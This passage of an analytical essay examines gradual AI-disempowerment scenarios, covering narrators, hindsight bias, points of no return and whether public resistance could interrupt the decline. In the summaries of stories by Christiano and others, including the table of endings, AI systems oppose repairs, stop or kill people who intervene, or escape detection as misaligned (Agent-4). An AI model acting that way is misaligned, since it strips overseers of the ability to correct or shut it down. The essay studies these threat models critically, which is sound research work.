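Observers might disagree about the result. Duvenaud puts the chance of doom by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70% to 80%. That figure includes faster takeovers, since he thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment, which an alignment failure or a quicker seizure of power then cuts short. Wiblin asked how much lower the figure would be if Duvenaud valued a future of intelligent beings competing and flourishing in ways he now finds unattractive, and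 he said 5% or 10% lower.

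## Who is telling the story, and from when?

A world without conscious beings would have nobody to describe how it came about. Other gradual failure stories have a milder version of this problem, because people who no longer understand their society can't easily explain how they lost control of it. Authors deal with this by choosing different narrators, and their choice affects how certain the ending seems and when the last chance of recovery appears to have passed.

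Christiano's 2019 post is mostly a prediction. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he writes from the present about what will or may happen, so he knows no more about the future than his readers, who can disagree with him at any step. In his 2021 story, a "we" living through the events narrates them in the present tense. Critch's "we" even reports its own extinction, which no real witness could do.

A retrospective narrator describes the failure as already past, the way a historian or an accident investigator would. This gives the account more authority than a forecast. The narrator can identify the warning that mattered and the year when somebody should have acted, and nobody inside the fiction can object that things might still turn out differently.

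### How can the narrator still know?

An accurate post-mortem needs reliable records and someone able to interpret them. A historian who survived the final breakdown in Christiano's 2021 story would have to work from reports that show everything going well, with help from an AI research assistant rewarded for producing work people like. She would probably write that humanity had defeated fraud and drone crime. If she could describe the breakdown correctly, the machines would not fully control what people know, and the story would end differently.

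A surviving narrator is implausible only in stories where people lose their judgement as well as their power. People who lose only their power can still describe what happened, as prisoners do when they write accurate memoirs. In the comfortable outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, a retired minister might publish a well-reviewed book explaining exactly how parliament stopped mattering, and it might change nothing. But if most of her readers agreed with her, her society would have reached recognition, however late, and neither of Christiano's endings includes that.

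### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors. The firm published it on 22 February 2026 but dated it 30 June 2028, and its narrator calls it a post-mortem on the pre-crisis economy. In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

The cause is a loop that starts when a company lays off office workers and spends part of the savings on AI. The workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. In one example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its total costs have fallen even though its AI budget has quadrupled, so weak demand doesn't slow the spread of AI. By 2028, labour's share of American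 output is 46%, down from 56% in 2024. The loop is close to the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but it takes about two years and hurts well-paid people first.

The narrator can explain all this because the story stops early, while people still have most of their institutions. Politicians are arguing over payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing. Demonstrators have blockaded the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks, and a presidential election is coming. The narrator jokes about still being in business in an economy that has automated memo writing. At the end, the narrator hopes people will adapt their institutions in time. Citrini Research then ends the fictional account and reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and they have time to act.

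Yet halfway through, the narrator calls Mastercard's report for the first quarter of 2027 "the point of no return". AI shopping agents have begun to avoid card fees of 2–3% by paying in digital currencies, and growth in card purchases has slowed from 5.9% to 3.4%. The phrase probably refers only to the payments business, since the narrator still hopes for a political rescue more than a year later. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean the date after which the whole economy could no longer be saved.

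### A history without a historian

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) has no named narrator and no fictional date of writing. Most of it is told year by year in the present tense, so it reads more like a running commentary than a history.

The last section, headed "2040+", describes a world where robots do the work of 4.5 trillion people, up from about 1 billion in 2035. Medicine can cure every disease and most Americans are comfortable, but some dictators have starved or tormented populations they no longer need. Developers have learned to control the goals of AI systems, and the systems obey. But some orders bring the systems' owners more power than others, which gives those owners more resources for the next round of orders. After many rounds, the world fills up with whatever spreads fastest. The people who own the machines on paper see their wealth rising, so they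 have no reason to stop, and they no longer understand what is happening. Governments struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on people.

In the final scene, most humans are "standing powerless as they watch the heavens get eaten by machines". L Rudolf L does not go on to tell readers what they can still do.

The narrator understands an economy that no human in the story understands, and refers to "this timeline" as if there were others, so the narrator can't be a person living in 2040. An obedient AI might have written the history, but then its owners could have read it and changed their orders. One commenter raised a related doubt by asking why humans need to understand the world if their AI systems are fully helpful. Christiano asked Critch much the same about AI chief executives and their boards. The ending works only if the owners never ask for such a history or don't care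 what it contains, and either might well be true of people whose fortunes keep growing.

L Rudolf L was less sure of the outcome than the narration suggests, and in a reply to another commenter saw plausible arguments for two quite different long-run futures. Either competition leaves no room for anything except growth, or somebody locks the world's arrangements in place for good.

*Survival Without Dignity*, a comic story by the same author, does have a retrospective narrator. On 26 January 2045, a man called Anthony sits by a hospital bed and explains the past 21 years to a patient who slept through them. He insists that it all worked out. A superintelligent AI was going to dismantle the other planets, but the American government paid for billionaires' holiday homes on them, and the residents used California's zoning law to protect their views. Famines come up only in a remark about obesity.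 Anthony almost forgets to mention a pandemic in 2035 that killed 1.3 billion people, including most of the patient's family. The story ends with a news broadcast, and the author never comments on it from outside the fiction.

Anthony can tell the story because he is one of the survivors, and he is much less surprised than his listener that they lived. Telling a story in hindsight can make a lucky escape seem like the natural outcome, just as it can with a disaster.

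### What knowing the ending does to the dates

Hindsight measurably changes how people judge real events, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group and false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

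Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurka victory was 21.3% among students who weren't told the result and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, and in all 24 comparisons people thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He calculated that reporting an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it.

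The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this the most important fact, while those who believed the Gurkas had won thought it mattered much less. The Mastercard report in the memo similarly gains importance in hindsight. On the day it came out, it would have looked like a disappointing quarter at a company whose revenue was still growing by 6%. The narrator can call it a point of no return only because the narrator knows what followed.

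Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as if they had not known it, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students tried to guess the answers of other people who didn't know the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people recorded their predictions before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they overestimated how confident they had been about the things they believed had happened. So a narrator's memory of having seen it all coming is unreliable without a written record. The memo's narrator does cite a warning that the firm sent out in January 2027, but also admits that some of what now seems obvious "really wasn't at the time".

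One of Fischhoff's explanations is that people reason backwards from the result. Someone who solves a maze from the exit doesn't notice where a person starting at the entrance would get lost.

These experiments measured how likely an outcome seemed, but hindsight also affects when the outcome seems to have become inevitable. Suppose the odds of permanently losing control double every year, so that the chance rises from 20% in the first year to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80% in the fifth, and a careful observer considers the loss practically settled at 80%. If hindsight doubles the odds throughout, somebody who knows the ending will reach 80% in the fourth year, a year too early. If the odds double only once a decade, the same bias makes the date ten years too early. The figures are only an illustration, but they suggest that hindsight makes the dates too early, and more so in slow stories than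 in fast ones.

The bias has limits, since only 2.1% of the people who had read an outcome in the first experiment thought it had been certain. The evidence for this design is also mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful 2021 repeat of the second experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias in hundreds of other papers, across many settings, so the general tendency is fairly well established, but the doubling of the odds is a rough guide at best.

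It is also uncertain how much of this applies to fiction. Fischhoff's students believed they were reading about real outcomes, whereas readers of the 2028 memo know it is invented, which may weaken the effect. But the effect may also be stronger in fiction, because a writer can choose every fact to fit the ending. Fischhoff took his passages from history books and case reports, which contained facts pointing in several directions.

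Learning how a real war ended also gives people some reason to revise their opinion of the armies, so part of the increase might be justified, whereas an invented ending isn't evidence of anything. A story can give readers a good reason to change their minds if it describes a mechanism they hadn't thought of, but they should find that mechanism just as convincing without the ending.

The past tense itself probably does little. Fischhoff mentions five other experiments in which people found possible outcomes equally likely whether he set them in the past or the future. Hindsight bias comes from knowing how things turned out. Readers of Christiano's *What failure looks like* learn that from the title, so his forecast may produce some hindsight bias too. L Rudolf L's scenario is in the present tense and has a neutral title, so first-time readers don't know the ending until they reach it.

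### The claim about 30% more reasons

In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. A retrospective failure story applies hindsight to a whole society in much the same way.

The evidence usually cited for premortems is a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online guide to the technique, they found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered it might happen. The finding is often stated more strongly, as when Alfred, a software vendor, describes a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify" the reasons for a failure.

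The original finding is about the number of reasons, not their accuracy. A team that thinks of thirteen reasons instead of ten is better off only if some of the extra three are good, and nobody can check them when the failure is imaginary. *The premortem* also describes the academic literature on the technique as thin, and the 1989 study is the only one that Klein's article cites. The study gives authors a modest reason to write as if the worst had happened, since they may think of more ways for it to happen, but it is not evidence that those ways are the likely ones.

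### Does a post-mortem discourage people from acting?

The gloomiest example of this voice is a short essay posted on LessWrong in 2025. The writer, who had help from Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, calls it a post-mortem on a patient who has not quite died. The essay has no future narrator and is mostly in the present tense, with some predictions. It tells "you" that you will gradually give up control because it is convenient. The main evidence is that people already stay on social media platforms they distrust, above all Elon Musk's X. In the last scene, everyone walks willingly into whatever comes next, while the technologists who worried about it watch from the best seats. The writer insists that "there is no red line" and that the essay is not a warning. It mentions ways out, such as decentralised online networks, but predicts that nobody will use them.

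One commenter replied that it was too early for "anticipatory postmortems" because the drama had not happened yet. The commenter made an exception for those that serve as a call to arms or warn against foolish action. The commenter also thought there was a red line after all, which people would cross by building AI with both the intelligence and the desire to disempower them.

The essayist and the commenter disagree about how people might lose control, as well as about tone. If it happens through thousands of small concessions, there is no particular day when a post-mortem becomes timely, so a writer may as well begin early. But if people lose control by building a certain kind of machine, a writer who produces a post-mortem beforehand is treating the decision to build it as settled while it is still open.

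*Problems with Premortems* (2021) summarises psychological studies that give some support to the worry about fatalism. People who imagined that they had failed became less overconfident, but they also tended to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill and effort. Retrospective AI stories can have the same fault. The memo's narrator decides that "the real villain is time", and the LessWrong essay blames inertia. A voter or a chief executive can't do much about either. The effect on readers may be smaller, though, because the people in the studies were making excuses for themselves, and most readers of these stories don't run AI companies and have less to excuse.

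Readers have reacted to these stories very differently. A few days after the memo appeared, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that it might have helped cause that week's fall in share prices, which would make it the first self-published fiction to do so. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Investors who sell their shares are mostly protecting themselves rather than being fatalistic. One reader of the memo wanted governments to restrict AI as they restrict nuclear weapons, but added that this would never happen.

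L Rudolf L's scenario ends more bleakly than the memo and makes no appeal to the reader, yet it prompted at least one practical proposal. In the story, the Chinese Communist Party guarantees that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese people, with a decent standard of living and the freedom to have children. One commenter thought a government would grant such a guarantee more readily now than later, and supported adding a similar one to the American constitution. Another reader concluded that the early 2030s would be a good time to leave for the Oort cloud, at the far edge of the solar system.

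## When does each ending imply that recovery stopped being possible?

Most gradual failure stories don't specify when recovery becomes impossible. The answer depends on who would attempt the recovery and by what means, so a point of no return has to be defined for a particular group with particular means. In Christiano's stories, people stop understanding what to do while they may still have the power to do it. In Critch's, people eventually understand the danger, but by then they can't stop the companies.

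### Influence can run out before AI takes power

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) argues that people should plan around the date they lose the ability to reduce AI risk significantly, rather than the day AI takes power. That date could come years before AI systems rule anyone, and before economic signs such as world output doubling in four years. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, often had to explain this in conversations about careers, where people reasoned that if a takeover might come soon, they should avoid plans that take a long time to produce results.

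Suppose a student starts six years of training to advise governments on AI. Governments stop listening after five years, and AI takes power after fifteen. She qualifies nine years before the takeover, but she can't affect it because governments stopped listening a year earlier.

Kokotajlo gave three examples of how it could be too late while people still appear to be in charge:

- A developer has confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Only another unaligned AI could oppose theirs, so the outcome is settled even if the conquest takes years.
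- Weaker AI systems are spreading through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep them out of powerful positions.
- AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but it has made politics so tribal that governments and AI developers will not take the risk seriously. Or the people who worry about AI have themselves fallen out or become worse at seeking the truth.

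The example of AI spreading through the economy is closest to a gradual failure story. Neither it nor the persuasion example requires an AI that resists its owners. People can still switch the machines off, but those who want to can't get enough others to agree.

Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord making the same point about climate change. Because the effects are so delayed, the world could pass a point of no return long before the worst harm arrives. Ord therefore recommends focusing on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time when the event happens. Kokotajlo adds that people might lose their influence over several years rather than in a day, and that they might already have begun to lose it.

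### The falling ball

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* for LessWrong's annual review of old posts, a critic agreed that the time to prevent a disaster comes before the disaster, but objected that Kokotajlo treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it exists only relative to a class of interventions.

The critic's example was a dropped 1 kg ball that somebody wants to catch in a net. The critic measured the net's strength in units of force, but the ball's weight stays the same as it falls, while its momentum grows by 9.8 kg m/s every second if air resistance is ignored. A net that can stop up to 19.6 kg m/s can catch the ball only in the first 2 seconds of its fall, and one that can stop up to 49 kg m/s can catch it only in the first 5. The ball falls the same way in both cases, so nobody can say when it becomes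 too late to catch it without knowing which net is available.

The height of the drop also matters. From a 100-metre tower, the ball lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of about 44 kg m/s. The stronger net could catch it at any moment before then, so for anyone holding that net, the point of no return is the landing. Kokotajlo's title is therefore true for people with limited means but may be false for people with very powerful means.

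The critic also pointed out that people can't use the date to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. A government has the same problem if it tries to decide which powers it needs by asking how long it has before it loses control of AI. No one can answer until the government says which powers it would use.

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed and had meant the same thing. His post had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group with some influence now, which could shrink drastically. He explained that he measured the loss from the group's current influence. Even if its members had far more influence five years ago, they reach the point of no return when most of what remains is gone. On this definition, a group that can still do something useful hasn't reached it yet.

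The critic still argued that influence over real events is so complicated that it probably drains away along a continuum, with no useful point to identify, even if a historian could date the AI takeover itself. A pessimist about alignment should think that most of this influence is already gone. Some went when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

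Another participant suggested reading Kokotajlo's date as a simplified model, like the last day on which a bomb could deflect an asteroid, as distinct from the day the asteroid hits. They noted that if every conceivable action counts, there is basically no point of no return, because somebody could always sit down at a computer and type in the code for a friendly AI. So the definition should count only actions that the group might really take.

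The critic is right about the concept, but Kokotajlo's use of it still works for planning, because a group that makes plans usually has some idea of its own powers. Readers of a gradual failure story have less to go on, because the narrator often says "we" without explaining whether that means voters, a government or all of humanity, and each has different means of recovery.

### What recovery requires

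Recovery is possible only while somebody can physically reverse the change, enough people or governments can act together, and they still know that they should. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

The 2025 post *AI Timelines and Points of no return* describes two points of no return. The "hard" one comes when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. The "soft" one comes when people could in theory still turn the systems off but no longer have enough geopolitical will to do it. According to the post, the soft point is about as irrecoverable as the hard one and quite likely to come first.

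AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's idea of "self-sufficient" AI is a possible marker for when people lose the physical ability to recover. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes this as AI systems that control enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to maintain themselves and grow without any human labour or thought. If a plague killed everyone, they could keep their power stations running, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. Until AI reaches that stage, people can stop working for the machines as a last resort, and the machines will eventually break down. The marker is rough because people might starve before the machines failed, and a self-sufficient system that still obeyed orders could be stopped by ordering it to stop.

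The loss of willingness is harder to date because willingness can come back. A commenter under *AI Timelines and Points of no return* asked how a lack of geopolitical will could be a point of no return when such will comes and goes. The commenter suggested that China's leader might decide superintelligence has to be stopped and threaten nuclear war over it, or that AI might destroy so many jobs that voters elect politicians who oppose it, but worried that four years between elections might be too long. The writer replied that the post should have been clearer, and that the soft point comes when everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains, not when interest in regulation is temporarily low. This answers the objection but makes the point hard to detect, because a legislature that has lost the ability to act looks much like one that is choosing not to.

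People can lose the ability to recognize a mistake even if they keep the power and unity to correct it. In his interview with Filan, Christiano said he was also scared of a risk separate from alignment, in which AI changes how people talk to each other and think about what they want. Society doesn't get many tries at this, because nobody stands outside it to point out a mistake. People who have gone down a bad path are "by construction now happy" with where they are, so they might not want to go back even if they could.

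Another commenter on the 2025 post said the real point of no return comes when even the elites can't find out that an AI is misaligned, or can't do anything about it. In the takeover branch of *AI 2027*, the commenter placed that point at the moment when Agent-4 is declared innocent. If nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the commenter would have looked for it earlier, among decisions such as using too little computing power for alignment checks. So people can dispute when recovery became impossible even in a story that has a climactic event.

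The table applies these requirements to the main endings. "Stated" marks what the author wrote, even if only as a possibility, and "inferred" marks a conclusion the author left to the reader.

| Ending | Could anyone physically reverse it? | Could enough actors coordinate? | Would they know they should? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fade-out in *What failure looks like* | Stated: automated systems eventually oppose large repairs, and people lose any real ability to change course. Inferred: before that, they could have switched systems off. | Stated: states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Inferred: a joint slowdown could have worked for a while. | Stated: there may be no point at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Inferred: knowledge fails before physical ability. |
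| Hidden breakdown in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Stated: people can shut everything down while they understand it. At the end, machines stop or kill those who intervene. Inferred: the ability shrinks in between. | Stated: a country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant. Inferred: the United States and China could have stopped together. | Stated: people lose the ability to tell real warnings from false ones. Inferred: they may still have had the power to act when this happened. |
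| Depletion in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* | Stated: by the time people are certain of the danger, they can't stop the companies. Inferred: an earlier attack might have worked, at great cost. | Stated, in version 1c: governments find no way to shut the companies down without civil war. Inferred: coordination fails first. | Stated: people eventually become certain. Inferred: cheap goods delay that certainty. |
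| Relative disempowerment in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues | Stated: states may become able to head off any challenge to their authority. Inferred: until then, people have enough money and legal power to change course. | Stated: countries that limit AI may lose power to countries that don't. Inferred: coordination is the main obstacle. | Stated: growth may hide the loss. Inferred: some people understand it, but too few. |
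| Absolute disempowerment in the same paper | Stated: people may struggle to meet basic needs or keep any autonomy. Inferred: they have already lost the means to force a change. | Stated: AI networks may use people in ideological battles, and states may become hostile to human decisions. Inferred: agreement on a large scale is very unlikely. | Stated: laws and markets may become incomprehensible. Inferred: people know that something is wrong but not how to fix it. |

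The order in which people lose these abilities affects what would have helped. In both of Christiano's endings, more physical power would be little use to people who don't know what to do with it, but a better understanding of the machines would have kept recovery possible for longer. Critch's characters needed to reach an agreement while the companies were still weak. In version 1c, physical ability and coordination are hard to separate, because human disagreement partly protects the machines by making civil war a prospect.

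Kulveit and colleagues give the least definite answer, since they believe people can still intervene but don't say when that will change. They propose measures that might give warning, such as AI's share of national output (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. They expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it.

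People can also lose the ability to recover and then regain it. Christiano expects the bang in *What failure looks like* to come when society is already weak, since that would be "the first moment that recovery is impossible". A society might survive a mass failure of its machines in peacetime but not in the second year of a war. If the war ended before the machines failed, the society could rebuild its reserves and perhaps be safe again for a time. So the loss of the ability to recover becomes permanent only if something goes wrong while society is weak, or if society never regains its strength.

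### An illustration with numbers

The figures here are invented. Suppose machines produce 10% of a society's output without human help, and that share rises by 4 percentage points a year. Reversing the change means giving up all the automated output at once. A fragile society can withstand losing 30% of its output, and a sturdier one can withstand losing 60%.

The two societies have the same technology and growth, but one has its last chance to reverse the change in year 5, when the automated share reaches 30%, and the other in year 12.5, when it reaches 60%.

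If neither society becomes alarmed until the automated share reaches 40%, in year 7.5, the fragile society is two and a half years too late to recover, while the sturdier one has five years left. The fragile society's citizens may agree completely about the danger and still be unable to do anything about it, like the people in the production web.

Societies need time to act once they become alarmed, because they have to pass laws, negotiate with other countries and train people to take over the work. If this takes three years, the fragile society has to start by year 2, when machines produce 18% of its output and hardly anyone is worried. The sturdier society has to start by year 9.5, when the share is 48%. It becomes alarmed in year 7.5, so it acts in year 10.5, when the share is 52%, with two years to spare.

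The delay doesn't change the result for either society at this speed, but it leaves much less room for the automated share to grow faster. If that share rose by 7 points a year, the sturdier society would become alarmed after about 4.3 years and be ready to act after about 7.3. By then machines would produce 61% of its output, and it would be too late. Christiano gave Filan a much faster estimate in 2021, guessing that it would take between one and five years to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour completely obsolete. On that timetable, a society that needed three years to organise might have to begin before it saw much cause for alarm.

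How much an earlier alarm or a shorter delay helps therefore depends on the society. If the sturdier society cut the delay to one year by preparing its laws and agreements in advance, it would have four years to spare instead of two. The same preparation wouldn't save the fragile society, which would also need to become alarmed by year 4, at a share of 26%. Measures like the ones Kulveit and colleagues propose could help it do that, but only if people treated such a modest figure as a reason to act.

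This result depends heavily on the assumption that people must give up all automated production at once. In year 7.5, the fragile society could instead give up automated production worth 30% of its output, after which machines would produce about 14% of what remained. It could then train more people and give up the rest later. So a slow reversal may still be possible when it is too late for a sudden one, provided the machines don't resist and no rival attacks while the society is poor.

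The amount of loss people can bear can also change. It could fall as they forget how to do the work themselves, or rise sharply if they learned that the alternative was extinction, since almost any loss that leaves survivors is better than that. A society that seems to have passed its point of no return might therefore regain a chance of recovery just by understanding its situation, as long as the machines can still be stopped.

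### No identifiable moment, but perhaps a last chance

Because the decline is gradual, a reader might conclude that there was never a last chance to reverse it. On this view, no single company's decision to install new software ended human control, so no decision did, and people could always have turned back a little later.

Philosophers know this reasoning from puzzles about vagueness. Removing one grain from a heap of sand doesn't seem to stop it from being a heap, yet removing grains one after another eventually leaves no heap. Some philosophers think the heap disappears at an exact number of grains, although nobody can know that number. Others think "heap" has a range of borderline cases, with no fact about which grain made the difference. On both views, ten thousand grains can make a heap and one grain can't. Likewise, a society could clearly be able to recover in one decade and clearly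 be unable to in another, even if nobody can name the year that changed.

Dates in these stories can be unclear for two reasons. Sometimes there is an exact date, but people don't know it. For example, someone may know only that the net will fail between 2 and 5 seconds, even though the limit is definite. In other cases the terms are vague, because "enough" coordination or a "significant" reduction in risk has no exact meaning. More research can help with uncertainty, but resolving vagueness also requires someone to decide what the words mean.

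In *What failure looks like*, Christiano doubts that people will ever agree that things have gone wrong. That is a doubt about recognizing failure, and it leaves open whether there was a last chance to recover that nobody noticed.

In one kind of case, though, recovery never becomes impossible. Suppose a serious attempt to regain control would have a 50% chance of success this year, and the chance halves every year. It never reaches zero, but after ten years it is about 1 in 2,000, and anyone who waited that long because there was still a chance would have made a terrible mistake. This case is close to what Kokotajlo's critic had in mind, and it gives people more reason to act early.

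People can still set a deadline when the boundary is blurred. People mature gradually, but the law has to set an age at which they can sign contracts, and eighteen is a workable choice. A government could decide to stop and review its policy when AI produces a quarter of national output, without claiming that 25% is the true tipping point. It would have to choose a figure low enough that recovery was still clearly possible.

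### Reversible steps can add up to an irreversible change

People may be able to undo each step of a gradual change but not all of them together. Suppose a country has 20 air traffic controllers and replaces them with software one at a time. Training a new controller takes two years of working beside an experienced one, who can train only one person at a time. When the first controller leaves, the country can replace her within two years. When only 10 are left, it can still get back to 20 in two years, since each of them can train one more. With one controller left, the number can only double every two years, so a full recovery takes about ten years, and once that controller leaves, nobody can train new ones.

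At each of the first 19 steps, an official could truthfully have told the public that the country could still go back. Going back depended on the remaining controllers, though, and the later steps removed them. The last step was no bigger than the others, and even after it the country might still recover, perhaps by borrowing controllers from abroad. Borrowing would be impossible if every country had automated its control towers by then, so a change that would be reversible in one country can become irreversible when every country makes it.

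The same thing can happen with political powers. Parliament might let AI draft its laws because the courts can still strike them down, and later let AI advise the courts because Parliament can still overrule them. Each decision looks safe because another institution can correct it, but together they leave nobody able to correct either one.

A whole change may still be reversible even when nobody can reverse a single step of it alone. In the middle of *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, stopping alone would be too damaging for either the American or the Chinese government, but they could still stop together. Shutting down the whole automated economy could therefore be easier than shutting down one country's share of it.

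## Would resistance or collapse supply the missing climax?

Recovery depends on people attempting it, and in most gradual failure stories few people try very hard. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this makes the stories implausible. He expects people to resist losing their jobs and independence, perhaps violently, while AI is still spreading. Other writers accept the slow decline but expect it to end in a sudden collapse. If either view is right, many of these stories stop before a climactic event.

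### The public as onlookers

Jedlička focuses on two accounts, *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. He credits them with bringing politics, economics and culture into a debate that had mostly been about machines. But he thinks both are still examples of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it.

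Jedlička's most specific complaint is that both accounts include only feedback that makes the risk worse. In this kind of feedback, called positive feedback, a change leads to more of the same, as when companies that profit from automation spend the money on lobbying for more of it. If a model has only loops that reinforce the decline, nothing inside the model can stop it. Both accounts leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating off in a warm room. For example, layoffs might anger voters, who then elect a government that taxes automation until it slows down.

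He also objects that both accounts assume people's present attitudes won't change, so the public passively watches its own displacement. Both also assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, which makes it easier for Kulveit and colleagues to imagine a "global and permanent" disempowerment. He finds the same simplification in Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of self-improving AI, though they state openly that they assume no outside disruption apart from limited resources.

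### What might redirect the story

People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will and all withdraw their money at once. Jedlička argues that, similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs matters less than whether the public blames it. Such beliefs become politically important once people organise around them. Marx's analysis of industrial capitalism gave workers' parties a programme and their opponents something to organise against. Jedlička imagines a similar split between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who know it mainly as the reason they lost their work or their independence.

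A single decision can also fix a technology's course for generations. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a struggle between railway companies over track width. The United States had more than twenty widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. Early choices about AI, such as whether companies publish their models, might last as long. Governments will also make different choices about AI. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a long tradition of social protection, the Chinese Communist Party can control the technology and what people read about it, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary measures.

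Some people may become attached to AI. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and found security in them while separated from their mothers. Others may resist it. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value want it back, so even an AI that gives excellent orders might provoke a revolt.

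Some of these mechanisms work against resistance. Lock-in makes a bad course harder to leave, people who love their AI companions will probably defend them, and a generous welfare state might prevent the unrest that would have slowed automation. Jedlička presents these mechanisms as reasons to expect many different futures, and they support that conclusion well, but they give weaker support to the idea that people will stop the decline.

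### Machine-breakers and screenwriters

People have often resisted new technology, but it is less clear that resistance works. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent thousands of soldiers to the textile districts. The Luddites lost to a state that depended on human soldiers, and a state with automated forces would presumably find such revolts easier to suppress.

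Another of his examples is the printing press, which spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed. Hardly anyone in those wars was fighting about printing. AI might similarly help cause an upheaval without being its target, in which case the upheaval might do nothing to restore control over AI.

Resistance is still small. Jedlička lists hunger strikes in San Francisco and London, an attempt by people in the AI industry to poison the data that models learn from, and union action. The Writers Guild of America had the clearest success. It went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how film and television studios could use AI. The writers had leverage because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Jedlička adds that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise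 than earlier workers were. That advantage lasts only while somebody needs their skills, so this kind of resistance has to come early.

He accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but thinks they could grow if they merged with other grievances, such as surveillance. Mass unemployment is another obvious grievance, and Chin says it could in turn lead to political instability and the breakdown of society.

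### A rupture caused by expectation

Jedlička separates two events that people usually treat as one. The technological singularity is a breakthrough in AI, such as a system that rapidly improves itself. The "social singularity", as he calls it, is a rupture in society caused by people expecting that breakthrough, and it could come first. Suppose an AI company announces that its next system will do all office work within a year. Unions call a general strike, share prices collapse, and a frightened government takes over the data centres. All this could happen before the company finishes the system, and even if the system would never have worked. The response has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protests and regulatory delays don't qualify by themselves.

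A prediction of the technological singularity could therefore defeat itself. Gradual failure stories could do the same, since anyone who believes one has a reason to prevent the failure it describes. But Jedlička says a government might crush the movement and entrench the existing order for decades, or people might ignore the warnings until the technology arrived anyway. He also cautions that humanity's past success in correcting its mistakes may be a poor guide to a world with AI cleverer than people.

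He doesn't try to date the rupture, because revolutions surprise even those who take part in them. A model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work he cites, shows why. In the model, 100 people are in a square. One will riot whatever happens, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to somebody who joins only after the other 99. The first rioter sets off the second, those two set off the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, the first person riots alone. An opinion poll would be unlikely to tell these two almost identical crowds apart.

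So a society can look passive for years and then erupt. This also makes Jedlička's critique hard to test. He accepts that events might follow the gradual stories for a long time before unrest interrupts them, so even decades of calm would not prove him wrong.

### Why the gradual stories have no successful revolt

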